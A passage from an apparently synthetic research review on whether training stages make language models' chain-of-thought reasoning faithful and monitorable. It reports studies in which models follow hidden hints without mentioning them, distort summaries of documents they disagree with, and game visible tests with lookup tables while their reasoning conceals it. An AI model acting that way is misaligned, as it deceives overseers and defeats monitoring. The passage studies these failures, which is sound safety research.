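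The paper attributes the gap at the fine-tuning stage to fine-tuning itself. This assumes that the base model had no gap, but it might well have had one. For example, if nearly every document in the pretraining corpus says that antibiotics don't cure colds, next-token prediction can make a model more likely to write that in a summary, even when the source says otherwise.

Zahraei and colleagues did test the Olmo 3 7B base model indirectly. They checked whether earlier checkpoints scored the final model's faithful summaries higher than its unfaithful ones. On safety-related documents, the base model preferred the faithful summaries more often than the final model did, and the preference dipped sharply after DPO. On other subjects, the final model preferred the faithful summaries more often. This suggests that later training made the model less faithful on sensitive subjects and somewhat more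 faithful on others. But the base model's preference between summaries written by another checkpoint doesn't show what it would write itself.

A model's summary can misrepresent a document even when its written reasoning faithfully shows what led to the summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often argued in its chain of thought that a document was misinformation, then declined to report the document's claim. The summary failed the test, but the chain of thought may have given the true reason. GPT-4o's unfaithful summaries more often followed a chain of thought about structure or style, with no consideration of whether the claim was true. That is closer to the concealment that the rival account predicts, although GPT-4o may sometimes have left out the reason without having been trained to hide it.

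The Olmo 3 results show that later training can make models less faithful in one of these ways and more faithful in the other. Preference tuning roughly doubled the gap in the models' summaries, so the tuned model would be more likely to distort a document it disagreed with. But the models' explanations of their decisions became more useful over the course of later training. For example, the tuned model's explanation of why it expected an employee to leave would be a better guide to what it would predict next.

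## What reinforcement learning on outcomes adds or removes

Outcome RL, usually the last stage of training, rewards a model for right answers whatever it writes before them. This could make its written reasoning more faithful if the model learns to rely on the steps because they help it earn the reward. But the text could also come to reflect the model's computation less, because nobody scores it.

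### When the reward can shape the text

In its simplest form, outcome RL samples a chain $c$ and an answer $a$, then changes the model's weights in this direction:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}[R(a)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(c \mid q)] + \mathbb{E}[R(a)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(a \mid q, c)]$$

The first term makes chains that precede right answers more likely. The second makes right answers more likely once the chain is there. Suppose the model already ignores its chain, so that its answer depends only on the question. The reward then has nothing to do with which chain the model happened to write, and the first term becomes

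$$\mathbb{E}[R(a)] \times \mathbb{E}[\nabla \log p_\theta(c \mid q)] = 0$$

The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible chains add up to one, so on average the reward doesn't push the chain's text in any direction. The text may still change, because the same weights produce both the chain and the answer, but nothing pushes it to become useful.

If the answer depends on the chain, the first term favours chains that lead to right answers. Both predictions can therefore be right, but for different questions. Outcome RL should strengthen written reasoning on questions where the model already relies on it, and let the text drift on the rest.

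### Forty tasks before and after

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, applied outcome RL to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small tuned model, on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. They measured how much the answer depended on the chain by cutting the chain after each of its $T$ tokens. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's answer after the first $k$ tokens, the "causal importance" of the chain is

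$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities agree and at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If the full chain makes an answer 95% likely, but the answer was only 10% likely for the first four-fifths of the chain, the score is about 0.34. If the answer was instead 90% likely from the start, the score is about 0.005.

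After outcome RL, causal importance had fallen on 19 of the 40 tasks and was below 0.1 on 18. Yu and colleagues infer that where the score is near zero, the model has in effect decided before it starts to write. But a model that works out its answer in the first tenth of the chain and spends the rest checking it would also score near zero, at about 0.04, even though its answer depended on what it wrote.

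A second measure tests whether the chain is clear enough to stand alone. The researchers deleted the answer from the chain and had another model, GPT-4o mini, answer from what remained, once with the question and once without it. A chain passes if both answers agree. This score fell on 17 tasks. On one that involves flipping and cropping a grid of numbers, the trained model improved while its chains shrank to vague plans. A low score doesn't always mean bad reasoning, though, because a chain may refer to numbers in the question without copying them.

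Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer the same tasks directly, and the results are the best evidence that some of these chains did not help the models reach their answers. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote no reasoning did about 5 percentage points better on average than those that reasoned. Where either score was higher, the models that reasoned did 18 points better.

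Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the other tasks, most chains became harder to follow without the question. Smaller improvements can apparently come from the second term of the update, which trains the model to answer better without training it to reason better in writing.

### What the model brings to reinforcement learning

If the chain mattered on a task before training, it tended to matter on that task afterwards. The rank correlation was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for the second measure. One would expect this if the reward can shape a chain only when the model already uses it.

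To test this, Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both scores had ended close to zero and, before RL, fine-tuned the model on explanations by o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained it only on the reasoning text, not the final answers. Without these examples, outcome RL lowered causal importance from about 0.1 to 0.05. After 64 examples, the same RL brought it to about 0.4, and the share of chains that could stand alone to about 65%. Even two or eight examples helped. Accuracy also rose further with more examples, to between 50% and 63%, compared with about 30% without any.

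So outcome RL can either build on written reasoning or let it weaken, depending on what the model could write beforehand. Here the useful starting habit came from fine-tuning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also varies the stage before fine-tuning, comparing Llama 3.2 3B with and without further pretraining. Low scores on its measure of faithfulness before RL distinguished the models that later failed to generalise. Further pretraining combined with fine-tuning on reasoning text gave the highest faithfulness before RL and the best generalisation after it.

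Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned before outcome RL, so its initial level of faithfulness reflects pretraining, midtraining and instruction tuning together. To attribute that level to pretraining, researchers would have to start from a base model.

### Outcome RL applied directly to a base model

Fu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-3B, training both the base and the instruction-tuned version on mathematics problems. They used the measures from their Mistral comparison. Ideally, random reasoning has a significant effect on the answer and a wrong suggestion has none. The table averages the results over six tasks (addition, multiplication, one set of competition mathematics problems and three sets of logic problems).

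| Starting model | RL updates | Effect of random reasoning | Effect of a wrong suggestion | Tasks with the ideal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 41.2% | 56.0% | 0 |
| Base | 600 | 67.8% | 15.1% | 1 |
| Base | 1,000 | 62.8% | 11.1% | 0 |
| Base | 2,000 | 64.9% | 15.4% | 2 |
| Instruct | 0 | 61.2% | 7.5% | 1 |
| Instruct | 200 | 53.0% | 7.7% | 2 |
| Instruct | 1,000 | 63.1% | 12.8% | 3 |
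| Instruct | 2,000 | 58.7% | 5.5% | 4 |

During outcome RL, the base model's answers came to depend more on its reasoning and much less on the user, which seems to match the optimistic prediction. But addition and multiplication account for nearly 90% of the increased dependence on reasoning in the first 600 updates. On addition, the model initially lost only 5% of its right answers when given random reasoning and 95% when given a wrong suggestion. After 600 updates, it lost 98% and 44%. On the logic problems, the effect of random reasoning averaged 38% at the start and 41% at the end.

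Some of the early change may also come from the base model simply learning to answer questions. Its answers initially depended less on its written reasoning than the instruction-tuned version's did, and 600 RL updates closed that gap. Instruction tuning might close it in the same way, without making the model's written reasoning more faithful.

The instruction-tuned model's results look better in the last column than in the others. The number of tasks with the ideal pattern rose from one to four, and Fu and colleagues conclude that outcome RL strengthens genuine causal links. But the average effect of random reasoning fell slightly, and on competition mathematics the effect dropped from 90% to 73%. The new ideal cases appeared because wrong suggestions stopped having a significant effect. On one logic set, a drop in that effect from 3.1% to 1.9% was enough for the task to count as ideal.

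So the instruction-tuned model mostly gained resistance to bad suggestions. That is valuable, but its reasoning about everything else may be no more faithful than before.

Fu and colleagues also tested this resistance by adding irrelevant facts to mathematics problems, such as "given that a = 7 and b = −5" where neither letter appears in the question. These additions at first cut the instruction-tuned model's accuracy by 39%, but by only about 17% after outcome RL. Across checkpoints of both models, the loss tended to shrink as the number of ideal tasks grew, though the correlation of −0.68 isn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). The two measures also overlap by design, since wrong suggestions are irrelevant additions to the prompt too.

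### Models that learn from a reasoning model's text

A cheaper way to make a reasoning model is distillation, which here means fine-tuning on a stronger reasoning model's chains of thought. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 each showed the ideal pattern on three of six tasks, no better than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose developers relied heavily on outcome RL, each showed it on five. Their results also fit the low rates of contradiction that Arcuschin and colleagues found when thinking models answered a question and its reverse.

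Distillation and outcome RL can produce chains of thought that look alike, but a distilled model learns by predicting its teacher's text, which doesn't require it to use the chain to reach its answer. Its training also never checks whether the chains it writes itself lead to correct answers. Outcome RL checks the answers the model reaches after writing its own chains, and reinforces the chains that led to correct ones.

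Distilled models' answers mostly do depend on their chains, contrary to what this explanation predicts. In eight of the nine cases where these models missed the ideal pattern, random reasoning had a statistically significant effect on their answers. They missed the pattern because wrong suggestions also had a significant effect, though some of those effects were tiny. For the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, wrong suggestions had an average effect of 2.5%, compared with 5.3% for the ordinary assistant built from the same base model.

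The more convincing comparison used the same base model and the same mathematics problems for both methods. Distillation gave higher accuracy on ordinary problems, but outcome RL did better when irrelevant facts were added. Applying outcome RL to a distilled model reduced its sensitivity to such facts but did not eliminate it. Perhaps a model that copies a teacher's finished reasoning learns which numbers the teacher tends to use, but not how to tell whether they are relevant.

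Distilled models may also report hints less often. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) gave two models hints on graduate-level science questions. In cases where the answer changed, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time. The models differ in developer, size and training data, so distillation is only one possible reason for the gap.

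### Whether a reader can detect a hint

Monitorability is how well a reader can detect a given behaviour from a model's text. It overlaps with faithfulness, but either can exist without the other. A chain of thought might mention a professor's hint out of habit even when the hint had no influence, or it might show the model's real reasons in a form that a reader can't follow.

Two 2025 papers, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, reported that such scores rise early in outcome RL and then level off or decline. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined when this happens by training two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, on different kinds of data. Both models had already been fine-tuned on long reasoning, so even their starting scores are weak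 evidence about the effects of pretraining.

The researchers scored a model by giving it hints toward wrong answers, such as a professor's opinion or a line of grading code, and having another model, the monitor, judge from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer. Suppose a hint raises the chance of the hinted answer from 20% to 60%. Then only two-thirds of the responses with that answer can be due to the hint. If the monitor flags half of all responses with that answer, its detection rate is 0.5 / 0.67 = 75%. The score is this rate multiplied by the rate at which the monitor correctly reports no influence when there was no hint or the model didn't follow it. If that second rate is 90%, the score is about 0.68.

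The table gives the average change for the two models.

| Training data | Gain in the first 300 updates | Further gain by update 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

(The checkable instructions ask for things that a program can verify.)

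The calculation exaggerates the early gains. Xiong and colleagues subtracted the starting score from the best score in the first 300 updates, then measured later gains from that peak. A score that merely fluctuated would also show an early gain followed by little change. This could explain the science result, though probably not the larger gains. On some tests, training Qwen3-4B on science clearly lowered its score.

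Better performance didn't reliably make reasoning easier to monitor. Training the distilled model only on instructions made its reasoning easier to monitor but lowered its overall accuracy. Allowing that model longer responses during training raised its accuracy slightly but lowered its average monitorability score from 0.36 to 0.29. Training on hard problems also led to a lower score than training on easy ones (0.21 against 0.39), even though a model should need its written steps most when problems are hard. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model succeeds too rarely on hard problems for the reward to give its reasoning a consistent form.

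### What the gains consist of

In most tests, the more monitorable checkpoints had less uncertainty about each next token. Xiong and colleagues think outcome RL may narrow a model's responses to a smaller set of patterns, which are easier to monitor. A model that used to mention a hint in some of its chains of thought might start mentioning it in nearly all of them without gaining any new insight into its own computation.

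They also measured attention, the weights that control how much each token draws on earlier text. In the more monitorable checkpoints, both the reasoning and the answer attended more to the prompt, while the answer often attended less to the reasoning. Since the hint is in the prompt, a model could draw on it twice, once to mention it in the chain and once to choose its answer. A monitor would then find the hint in the chain, but the hint would affect the answer directly from the prompt rather than through the chain.

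This makes it hard to claim that outcome RL repairs faithfulness. The model may have learned to go through everything in its prompt, which would also explain why instruction data helped most. That habit would help in a hint test because the cue is always in the prompt, but it wouldn't help with a bias the model learned in training, such as the lean toward Yes on questions about page counts.

The attention results are only suggestive. The weights at each token sum to one, so more attention to the prompt tends to mean less attention to the reasoning, even if the reasoning still determines the answer. Xiong and colleagues also changed the conclusion at the end of a chain and checked whether the answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that were easier to monitor also tended to follow the altered conclusion on most tasks, so monitorability and reliance on the chain seem to have risen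 together in that model. For the distilled model, the relationship varied.

Olmo 3 could help test the idea that narrower output explains the gain. Ettinger and colleagues released the RL-Zero models, which they made by applying outcome RL directly to the base model, and they removed any overlap between the RL questions and the earlier training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 responses per prompt from these and other 7-billion-parameter Olmo models. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety of meaning, while the Think model kept 38% and the Instruct model 34%. In the Think branch, nearly all the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, and outcome RL restored a little of the variety.

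If narrowing makes reasoning easier to monitor, the RL-Zero models should gain little, and the Think models should gain most during fine-tuning. This prediction is loose because Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of final answers, not uncertainty within the reasoning. Nobody appears to have published a test of faithfulness on the RL-Zero models. The Olmo 3 explanations that Mayne and colleagues scored highest came from a Think model after extended outcome RL, but that model had already been through fine-tuning and preference tuning.

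### When the reward pays for a shortcut

In the experiments so far, the hints appeared only in the tests, but Jia and colleagues also put them in the training data. They trained Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. The model increasingly followed the guess even when it was wrong, and its accuracy levelled off near 75%. Its chains seldom contained the guessed number. Counting any appearance of the number as a mention is generous, since a chain that solved the problem correctly would often contain it by coincidence.

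The researchers then changed the number in either the prompt or the chain. As ordinary outcome RL continued, changes to the prompt affected the answer more, relative to changes to the chain. This supports the pessimistic prediction more directly than omissions from the chain do, because it shows the prompt influencing the answer without going through the written reasoning.

In a second task, Gemma 3 4B had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. It learned to write lookup tables that returned the expected outputs. It passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of hidden ones, and its reasoning almost never revealed that it was doing this.

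RL can make a model less likely to mention the hints it follows, even when training contains no hints. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary mathematics and added wrong hints only in the tests. As training went on, the model acknowledged a smaller share of the hints it followed. This seems to conflict with the early gain that Xiong and colleagues saw from mathematics, although that gain later partly reversed. Their models had also learned to reason at length before RL began, whereas Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was an ordinary assistant. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) likewise reports that faithfulness often declines during RL in models that handle both images and text.

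Outcome RL doesn't have to cause these declines. When Yu and colleagues added either of their two scores to the reward, both scores generally rose and accuracy changed little. Jia and colleagues kept the reward but changed the update, so that a right answer could alter the weights only through the positions where the model had written its chain. On the mathematics problems, the model trained this way followed wrong hints about as often as before, but it kept mentioning them. On the faulty programs, it still wrote lookup tables, but its reasoning now usually showed this.
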